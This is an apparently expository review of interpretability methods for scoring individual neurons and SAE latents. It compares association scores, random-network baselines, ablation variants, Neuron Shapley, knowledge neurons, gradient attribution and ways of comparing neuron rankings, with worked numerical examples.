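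Bolei Zhou and coauthors had earlier called units with a precision above 0.75 object detectors. Gale and colleagues found that precision and CCMAS gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. The most selective units missed many members of their class, responded to many other photographs, or both. Gale and colleagues got similar results for units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Network Dissection accepts a label when the IoU exceeds 0.04, so the area where the unit is active and the area showing the object may overlap very little.

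Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This holds for the classes they tested, but a low hit rate for lamps might also mean that the unit detects something narrower, such as lampshades seen from below, and is only mislabeled. Recall and false alarms over the whole dataset at least show the mismatch between the unit and its label.

### Networks with random weights

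A network with random weights has learned nothing, so running the same analysis on one shows how high the scores can get without any learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this a formal test: randomise the network *B* times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and use the permutation formula above with the random networks in place of the shuffles. With 100 random networks per task, the results were:

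- For sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. The later layers showed an upward trend.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random versions.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, a probe on the input embeddings of Pythia-160m (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) already explained about 45% of the variance. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained final layers were about 25 standard deviations above that baseline.

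A random network does this well because each word still produces its own pattern of activations, and a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with negative reviews.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found something similar for SAE latents. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what activates the latent, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated it. In the largest model, the AUROC of these judgements was about the same for trained and random weights. It fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

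The latents in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A latent for the word "return" is easy to explain and gets a high score, but it requires no learning. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find more in trained models, but an average interpretability score can't show it. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in small models, and they mention earlier work in which such scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

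In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE but kept the language model trained. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and let the SAE learn only when to activate them. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each latent is active. In a third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 in sparse probing, compared with 0.72. A high score therefore doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's own directions. The latents may still be meaningful, because every version learned some of its weights from a trained model.

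They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real data, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%.

Comparing a trained network with random networks supports only limited conclusions. If the trained network scores no higher, the score is not evidence that it learned anything, but the information may still be present and the network may still use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, many of which a probe can read directly from the input embeddings. If the trained network scores higher, training made a difference, but perhaps not for the concept being tested. Training presumably also improves a network's representation of topic, so a topic neuron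 mistaken for a sentiment neuron would pass this test too. Neither result shows whether changing the neuron would change the output.

For choosing single neurons, a random rotation is often a more useful baseline. It multiplies each activation vector by a random orthogonal matrix, which replaces the neurons with an equal number of random perpendicular directions and keeps all the information in the layer. A linear probe with an L2 penalty does exactly as well on the rotated activations as on the originals. If the best neuron scores no higher than the best rotated direction, there is no reason to single out that neuron, even if its score is far higher than a random network could reach.

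## Scoring units by what happens when they are changed

Effect scores measure or estimate how much the output changes when one changes a neuron. Most take more computation than association scores, and they depend heavily on how one changes the neuron.

### Ablation and the replacement value

A ranking by ablation takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and an output to measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.
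2. Run the network on each input and record the output.
3. Run it again with one neuron's activation replaced by a reference value, and let the later layers recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Average the size of the change over the inputs, then go back to step 3 for the next neuron.

The reference value can be zero, the neuron's mean activation, or its activation on another input (resampling). Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose a fourth option, the peak. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin.

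The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the output is the sum of the activations of two neurons, P and Q. P has an activation of 5 on every input, while Q has 4 on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The table gives the average size of the change in the output.

| Replacement | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.5 |
| Resampled | 0 | 1.5 |
| Peak | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks P first, and the other three methods rank Q first. P acts as a constant that the rest of the network depends on, so setting it to zero disrupts the network even though P carries no information about the input. Zero ablation is therefore a poor way to score neurons like P when the goal is to find what makes the network treat one input differently from another.

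Pochinkov and his coauthors distinguish two ways ablation hurts a network. It removes the neuron's information, and it gives later layers a value they rarely see, which acts as noise. A good replacement value removes the information and adds little noise. They tested this on neurons inside attention blocks, in three language models and an image classifier (ViT). The table gives accuracy in per cent after ablating a random half of these neurons.

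| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Resampled | 25.97–29.90 | 17.93–27.01 | 16.10–24.83 | 39.29 |

Peak ablation did the least harm in the language models, though its lead over mean ablation is small. Zero, mean and peak ablation give similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Only the minority centred elsewhere have ranks that depend on which of the three is used. Resampling looks much worse here, partly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Replacements from a closely matched prompt would probably add much less noise.

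### Neuron Shapley

As mentioned earlier, ablating one neuron at a time misses duplicates. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, dealt with this by borrowing a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. It averages a neuron's contribution over all the subsets of other neurons that it could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

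*N* is the set of all neurons, and *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when the neurons in *S* work normally and all others are held at their means. Suppose two neurons are duplicates, and performance is 1 if at least one of them is working and 0 otherwise. Adding one duplicate to the empty set raises performance by 1, and adding it when the other is working doesn't change performance, so each gets a score of 0.5. Ablating one neuron at a time would give both a score of zero.

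This is the only way to divide up the performance that satisfies three conditions: a neuron that never affects the performance scores zero, interchangeable neurons score the same, and a neuron's scores for two performance measures add up to its score for their sum.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large network. Inception-v3, the main image classifier in the study, has 17,216 neurons, so the number of subsets has more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimated the result by shuffling the neurons, ablating them one after another in that order, and averaging the performance drop from each neuron's removal over many shuffles. They abandoned a shuffle once the network had stopped working, and they stopped sampling neurons that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each of these shortcuts reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten.

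Removing the 10 highest-scoring neurons lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random neurons did not change its accuracy. When neurons were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, about twice as many had to be removed to produce the same drop in accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou also scored neurons by their effect on how well the network recognised a single class. For dumbbells, one of the critical neurons responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them. The second neuron's high effect score is correct, because the network relies on it, but it would be a mistake to catalogue it as a dumbbell neuron.

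Scores can also be negative. In a smaller network that classified faces by gender, removing the neurons with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Ghorbani and Zou appear to have scored the neurons on the same photographs they used to measure the improvement, so some of the gain might not carry over to new faces.

Apart from the computation it requires, the main drawback is that the score describes a neuron's role across a range of damaged networks. Someone who wants to know what happens when one neuron is removed from the intact network would do better to remove it and measure the effect.

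### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons in BERT that produce particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave the model sentences with the answer blanked out and scored each neuron by integrated gradients. This method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $\overline{w}_i$ and adds up the gradient of the correct answer's probability *P* along the way:

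$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \overline{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \overline{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\gamma \;\approx\; \frac{\overline{w}_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\overline{w}_i\right)}{\partial w_i}$$

The gradient at a neuron's actual activation can be misleading on its own. Suppose an output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher activations, and the neuron's activation is 3. The gradient there is zero, although zeroing the neuron would lower the output by 1. Of the 20 evenly spaced steps from 0 to 3, six fall where the gradient is 1, so summing the gradients and multiplying by the step size gives 6 × 3/20 = 0.9, close to the true effect.

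Taken literally, the integral for a single neuron is *P* at its actual value minus *P* at zero. This is the drop caused by zero ablation, and one extra run would give it exactly. The advantage of using gradients is speed. BERT has 36,864 of these neurons, and Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. That is far too little time to compute 6.6 million separate gradients, so they presumably scaled all the neurons in a layer together. In that case, the scores divide the effect of zeroing the whole layer among its neurons.

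"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" phrased each fact in several ways to filter out neurons that respond to wording rather than to the fact. For every prompt, it kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum, and then kept those that at least 70% of the prompts shared. It adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The result of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore largely due to this adjustment, and doesn't show that BERT stores facts in about four neurons.

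Dai and colleagues selected neurons for their effect on the probability of the correct answer. Zeroing these neurons lowered that probability by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When they selected neurons by high activation instead, zeroing lowered it by only 1.47%. This comparison somewhat favours the first method, because the test measured the same probability used to select the neurons, apparently on the same prompts. The neurons selected by the first method were also fairly specific, with two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, sharing only 0.09 neurons on average.

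*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. The paper used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one determiner, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". One neuron in BERT had high scores for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". The method traced grammatical number, which is not a fact about the world, to two neurons as easily as it traces facts.

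They also found that changing these neurons shifts probabilities but has little effect on which word the model ranks highest. This is compatible with the 29% drop, since a probability of 0.60 for "Dublin" would fall to about 0.43, which may still be far ahead of any other city. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They argue that if an edit had really changed the model's stored knowledge of Canada's capital, the model should also give the right country when asked about the new capital, and its answers should stay consistent when synonyms are used. ROME, a related method that edits MLP weights, failed both tests.

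The criticism is mainly of the word "knowledge", and I think it is correct. Changing the neuron does change the probability, but a score based on one blank in one kind of sentence can't show what else depends on that neuron.

### Attribution

Ablating every MLP neuron of Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 prompts would take about 240 million runs. Attribution estimates all of these effects from 1,000 runs and 1,000 backward passes. Write *H* for the activations, *F*(*H*) for the output, and Δ(*H*) for the edit, meaning whatever the intervention adds to the activations. Close up, a smooth function looks like a straight line, so for a small edit

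$$F(H + \Delta(H)) \approx F(H) + \Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)$$

where the gradient ∇*F* lists how fast the output changes with each activation. Subtracting *F*(*H*) and averaging over prompts gives the attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

A neuron's attribution depends on the intervention. Suppose a neuron with a mean activation of 1.5 has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 on some prompt. Zero ablation changes the activation by −2, so its estimated effect is −0.6. Mean ablation changes it by −0.5, so its estimated effect is −0.15. Steering the neuron up by 1 has an estimated effect of +0.3.

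One backward pass is enough because it computes the whole gradient. It works back from the output, using the chain rule at each layer to get the output's derivatives with respect to that layer's activations from those for the next layer. The activations are already available from the ordinary run, so each neuron then needs only one multiplication. For an SAE latent with activation *z* and direction **d**, zero ablation subtracts *z***d**, and the estimate is −*z* **d** · ∇*F*.

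### Why recorded activations don't settle the effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that association alone, without gradients, can't in general predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation in the data, and the output equals the second neuron's activation. A probe on the first neuron finds that the output rises by 1 whenever that neuron's activation does, but steering the first neuron doesn't change the output. If the output equalled the first neuron's activation instead, the recorded data would be identical, but steering that neuron would change the output exactly as the probe predicts.

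Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Recorded activations show how the output behaves only in the directions in which the activations vary. An intervention that moves them in any other direction could have an effect of any size and either sign. This limit applies to correlations, differences of means, probe weights and every other score that uses only activations and outputs. More prompts help only if they make the activations vary in the missing direction.

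In their data, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit pointed in directions in which they had recorded no variation. This figure may overstate the problem, because they compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten of the thousands of dimensions.

They then worked out exactly why a linear probe gets the effect wrong. The probe's prediction is its slope times the average change in the activation it reads, and the gap is

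$$\text{probe's prediction} - \text{attribution} = s + c - e$$

- The Stein residual, *s*, arises when the output doesn't follow a straight line. If a latent is 0 on some prompts and 10 on others, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere in between, the probe finds a slope of 0.1. A small change on any of these prompts would do nothing.
- The omitted-variable term, *c*, arises when other activations move together with the one the probe reads, but the intervention leaves them alone, as with the two identical neurons. It also covers edits at tokens that the probe doesn't read.
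- The edit–gradient covariance, *e*, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive. Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 on a quarter of prompts, with a gradient of 0.5 there, and both are 0 elsewhere. The average edit times the average gradient is −1 × 0.125 = −0.125, but the attribution is −0.5. This term is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt.

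### How well gradients predicted the effects

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each, on eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected most of the latents with FDFI, an association method that accounts for correlations between latents.

For these latents, the attribution of a steering edit was typically 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's slope. For another set, selected for having the steepest slopes, the slopes were about 130 to 400 times the actual effect of a small steering step. Attribution was closer than the slope to the actual effect in all 380 cases, but this is nearly guaranteed for small steps, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change.

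Larger steps are a better test of attribution. When Guo and colleagues moved the activations by as much as each latent's highest recorded activation, attribution still predicted the correct sign in at least 93% of cases. At five times that distance, the error was more than half the size of the attribution itself for 65 to 74% of the FDFI latents.

They also zeroed the FDFI latents one at a time and compared the results with the two predictions. The errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within each task.

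| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe scores worse than chance mostly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero change for any latent that is inactive there. Probes that read an average over all prompt tokens rarely predicted zero, but they still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases. A fairer probe would therefore look better than the table suggests, but still not reliable.

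For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Zeroing the first-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though this edit was only about a quarter as large, so that latent had been suppressing the correct answer. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues say they chose the example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it illustrates the difference but isn't evidence of how common it is.

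A comparison on held-out prompts provides better evidence. Each method selected up to ten latents per task, and the latents in each set were zeroed together. The attribution sets had larger effects than sets selected by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets selected by difference of means in 24 combinations and FDFI sets in 23, though the advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. The comparison also favored attribution because that method chose latents whose estimated effects add up in one direction. The other methods ignored direction, so their sets could contain latents whose effects cancel out.

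Adding up estimates for a set can fail even when the individual estimates are good. For a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed gradients predicted that zeroing either set of ten would make "Italian" more likely, but zeroing either one made it less likely. The main limitation besides such first-order errors is the narrow range of the tests, which covered four model–SAE pairs, each at a single layer, and eleven tasks with fixed answers. Llama contributed only 23 latent–task pairs to the single-latent tests.

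### Probes and ablation in image classifiers

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probing neurons with ablating them in four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each image class, they sorted the neurons of every layer into a four-by-four grid, with equal numbers in each cell, by selectivity (average activation on the class minus average activation on other classes) and magnitude (average activation on all images). For each cell, they trained a probe to recognise the class from its neurons, then zeroed those neurons and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible labels.

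Probes worked best on the most selective neurons, including those that respond more to everything except the class. Zeroing neurons of this last kind had no effect on recognising the class, although a probe can use them well. Recognition usually suffered most when the zeroed neuron was both the most selective and the most active. Zeroing that neuron in one layer of AlexNet lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places out of 1,000, whereas no neuron in any layer lowered "junco" (a bird) by more than 60. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, other neurons also mattered.

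So the neurons that are useful for predicting a class from activations overlap only partly with those that are necessary for the network to recognise it. The role of magnitude is less clear, because zeroing a large activation changes it more than zeroing a small one. Mean ablation might have shown a weaker effect of magnitude, just as it lowered the score of neuron P.

### Backup and relearning

Even without an exact duplicate, other neurons may take over when one is removed. McGrath and coauthors, whose work Pochinkov and colleagues cite, call this self-repair the hydra effect. If the output is the larger of two activations, 3 and 2.9, zeroing the first lowers the output by only 0.1. Attribution errs in the opposite direction, estimating an effect of −3, because the output currently follows the first neuron exactly and the gradient is therefore 1. In the earlier example, where the output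 stopped rising at 1, attribution gave zero and ablation gave the larger effect. When the two scores disagree strongly for a neuron, it is worth checking how the output changes as the neuron's activation goes from its actual value to zero.

Training affects how much redundancy a network has. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their face classifier with dropout, which randomly zeroes neurons during training and so encourages the network to spread its computation across them. Removing the most important neurons harmed this version less, though removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

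Further training can also restore what ablation removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They used Probeless to rank all the neurons for place names, permanently zeroed the top half, and trained the models again. The table gives F1 for all types of name. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

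| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs. Place names had been most prominent in its last layer, but after retraining they were most prominent two layers earlier. The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to related concepts before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Lo and colleagues caution that this link with earlier concepts is only a tendency.

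This recovery shows that removing a concept's neurons gives no lasting protection if someone trains the model further. The recovery is not very surprising, since the training data contained labelled place names. DistilGPT2 ended up above its starting score, so part of its gain was ordinary improvement from more training rather than recovery.

In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did much more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, which is hard to explain if the ranking had identified the neurons the model needed most. Lo and colleagues consider this expected because random neurons are unlikely to capture coherent concepts, but that would be a reason for random removals to do less damage. This seems more like another case in which an association score did not identify the neurons with the largest effect.

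### Unnatural activations and the subspace illusion

The later layers of a network have learned to handle the activations that ordinary inputs produce. A large edit gives them different activations, so the effect may reflect how they respond to unusual values more than the neuron's usual function. Neuron P is never zero on real inputs, so zero ablation tests a situation that never arises. Neuron Shapley has the same problem on a larger scale because it switches off many neurons at once. Comparing several replacement values helps, as does comparing the effect with that of random edits of the same size.

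Even an edit that produces exactly the expected output can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching, which copies activations from one input into the run on another. One can patch a single direction **v** of length 1 and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

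where **h** and **h**′ are the activations on the two inputs. If the output then behaves as though the concept had changed, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents the concept along **v**. Makelov and colleagues show that the patch may instead work through a "dormant parallel pathway", which ordinary inputs don't activate.

A layer with three neurons can illustrate this. Suppose that for an input *x* the activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and that the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output. Suppose we then patch the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.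 The patch appears completely successful, even though it didn't change the third neuron. Patching the first or second neuron alone would not have changed the output.

This matters most when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search can combine a neuron that tracks the concept with a dormant one that changes the output. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that the network uses the direction, though they don't reject patching directions in general.

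Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated the directions.

The objection to the definition has some merit. In Gemma-2-2B, a matrix maps the 9,216 neurons of each MLP to 2,304 numbers, so at least 6,912 dimensions can't affect its output. Nearly any direction among those neurons therefore has a part that can't affect the output, and finding such a part is not in itself a reason for suspicion. It is more useful to check whether the part that does affect the output varies on ordinary inputs. In the three-neuron example it doesn't, because the second neuron is always zero.

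## Testing whether one ranking of neurons is better than another

Suppose two methods rank the 768 neurons in a layer of BERT for grammatical gender, and their top tens have little in common. Nobody knows the correct order, so researchers usually train a probe on the top *k* neurons of each list and prefer the list whose probe is more accurate. But many rankings also come from a probe, often the same kind used to test them. High accuracy could then be due to well-chosen neurons or just to a good probe.

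### Separating the ranking from the probe

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the effect of the ranking from that of the probe by testing every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They started with three rankings, which came from the weights of a linear probe, a greedy search with a Gaussian probe, and their own method, Probeless. They added the reverse of each and a random order, for seven in total, and gave each probe the top *k* neurons of every ranking. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, covering nine languages and layers 2, 7 and 12 of a multilingual BERT.

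A reversed list puts the supposedly least informative neurons first, so it should do worse than a random order, which should do worse than the original list. This held in almost half of the combinations, regardless of the probe. In the others, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, once it had enough neurons, was more accurate with a random or reversed list than the linear probe was with its own list, and sometimes it was the other way round.

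The Gaussian probe did well partly because it memorised. It had lower probe selectivity than the linear probe, and it outperformed the linear probe with bad lists in most of the part-of-speech combinations, where memorising words helps a lot. It did badly where few informative neurons had Gaussian activations. In those cases, adding neurons could lower its accuracy, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common label.

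One can compare rankings fairly by using the same probe for each, but which ranking is better can still depend on how many neurons one keeps. The linear probe was more accurate on the Gaussian method's list than on its own when few neurons were kept, but less accurate when many were. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy search works best for the first neuron, where it tries every option, and misses more good sets as the list grows. The probe was usually least accurate on Probeless's list.

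### Which ranking finds the neurons the model uses?

Probe accuracy measures only what one can read from the neurons. In a second test, without probes, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top *k* neurons at every word that has the attribute. The model received the whole sentence as input, so without these changes it could reproduce each word.

Counting errors alone would give a high score to any change that wrecks the output, so they counted how often the model produced the right dictionary form of a word with the wrong grammatical value. For example, when they changed the neurons for tense, turning "makes" into "made" counted, but turning it into "prepared" or "make" did not. They ran this test in English, Spanish and French.

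They compared zero ablation with a method they call translation, which shifts the neurons towards another value of the attribute:

$$\mathbf{h}_S \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_S + \boldsymbol{\alpha}_S \odot \left(\mathbf{q}(z') - \mathbf{q}(z)\right)_S$$

Here *S* is the set of selected neurons, **q**(*z*) is the average activation vector over words with the value *z* (masculine, say), and **q**(*z*′) is the average for the other value. The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron has its own multiplier, from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest.

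For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons produced the wrong word 49% of the time. In 37% of all cases, the stem was right but the gender was wrong, so three out of four errors were of the intended kind. Ablating the same 50 neurons produced errors 1% of the time, none of the intended kind. In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 400 neurons without affecting the output. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but these were mostly meaningless punctuation.

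The two methods probably give different results partly because translation changes activations more. Suppose the top neuron averages 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones. Zeroing it changes a typical masculine activation by 0.2, while translation with a multiplier of 8 raises it by 2.4, to 2.6. This is far above the feminine average, so the later layers receive activations they would rarely receive otherwise. But an unusual activation wouldn't necessarily produce the right stem with the wrong gender, and random and reversed lists had little or no effect under the same procedure.

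The table gives the share of words with the right stem and the wrong value, measured at the point where translating more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons at that point is in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
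| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless, the weakest ranking in the probe tests, has the highest share in five of the nine rows and never needs more neurons than the others. The Gaussian ranking, which did well in the probe tests, never comes first. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a layer encodes only partly overlaps with the information the model uses, and that Probeless is better at finding the neurons the model uses.

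The first conclusion is sound, but the test favours Probeless. Translation shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, Probeless's top *k* neurons therefore receive the largest total shift of any *k* neurons in the layer. As in the probe tests, the method that produced a ranking also helps to score it. A fairer comparison would make the total shift equal for every list.

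The Gaussian ranking is also at a disadvantage because its greedy search leaves out duplicate neurons. When the selected neurons are shifted, the duplicates still carry the original gender to later layers. Probeless tends to include the duplicates, so they are shifted too. The Gaussian neurons may therefore matter just as much to the model, but be too few to outweigh the duplicates left unshifted.

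A more direct approach is to rank the same neurons once by association and once by effect. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) does this for neurons in attention heads. The effect score is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when a neuron is ablated. The association score is the mutual information between a neuron's activation, sorted into eight bins, and whether a text is about computer networks. The paper points out that the two rankings can disagree because they measure different properties, so one can't be used to judge whether the other is correct.

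### Agreement between methods as evidence

Fan and colleagues tried to compare rankings without using probes or interventions. They first showed that probe accuracy can reveal little about the quality of a ranking. With 100 neurons from BERT, a linear part-of-speech classifier had an accuracy of 0.95 to 0.98 for the four ranking methods they tested, and 0.92 for randomly chosen neurons. With 30 neurons the gap was wider, at 0.91 to 0.95 compared with 0.81, so small sets are better for telling rankings apart.

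They take the high random score as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task. It could also mean that parts of speech can be read from many neurons, as sentiment could from most random groups of 100 neurons in Radford and colleagues' model. A control task with random labels could help distinguish these explanations.

Their alternative is to let the methods vote, on the premise that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative. If *S*ᵢ is the set of top neurons from method *i*, and there are *M* methods, the average overlap is

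$$\text{AvgOverlap}_i = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

Two lists of 50 that share 30 neurons have an overlap of 30/70, or 0.43. The second score, NeuronVote, accounts for the order of each list. Neurons get points for their rank on each method's list, with the most for first place, and those with the highest totals form a consensus list. A method's score is its overlap with that list.

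The table combines the accuracies with the voting scores for BERT. The voting scores are averages over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12.

| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | – | – | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 penalty | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 penalty | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
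| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | – | – | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

An average overlap of 0.269 means that two lists of 50 share about 21 neurons. The best methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons with each other. Probeless had the highest average overlap, and Fan and colleagues call it the most consistent method. The L2 probe was the most accurate but ranked fourth in overlap.

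The premise is weak because methods with the same bias also agree. Three of the six methods are the same linear probe with different penalties. Suppose these three produced identical lists, and each of the other three selected neurons that were on no other list. The linear probes would each score 2/5 = 0.4 and the others zero, regardless of which list was best. If Fan and colleagues had included only one of the linear probes, every method would have scored zero.

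Probeless isn't one of these three, so block voting can't fully explain its first place. But it looks for much the same thing as they do, neurons that separate the labels. Antverg and Belinkov gave this similarity as the reason Probeless usually agreed more with their linear probe than with the Gaussian method. The Gaussian method's low score is also hard to interpret, because the method deliberately avoids duplicates. It will therefore disagree with methods that keep them, even if every neuron it chooses is informative.

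All six methods also use the same activations and labels, so they can all rank the same neurons highly because those neurons track a confound, such as review length, or match the labels by chance. A random choice of neurons, which scores 0.021, is therefore too easy a baseline. The methods' agreement on shuffled labels would be a better one.

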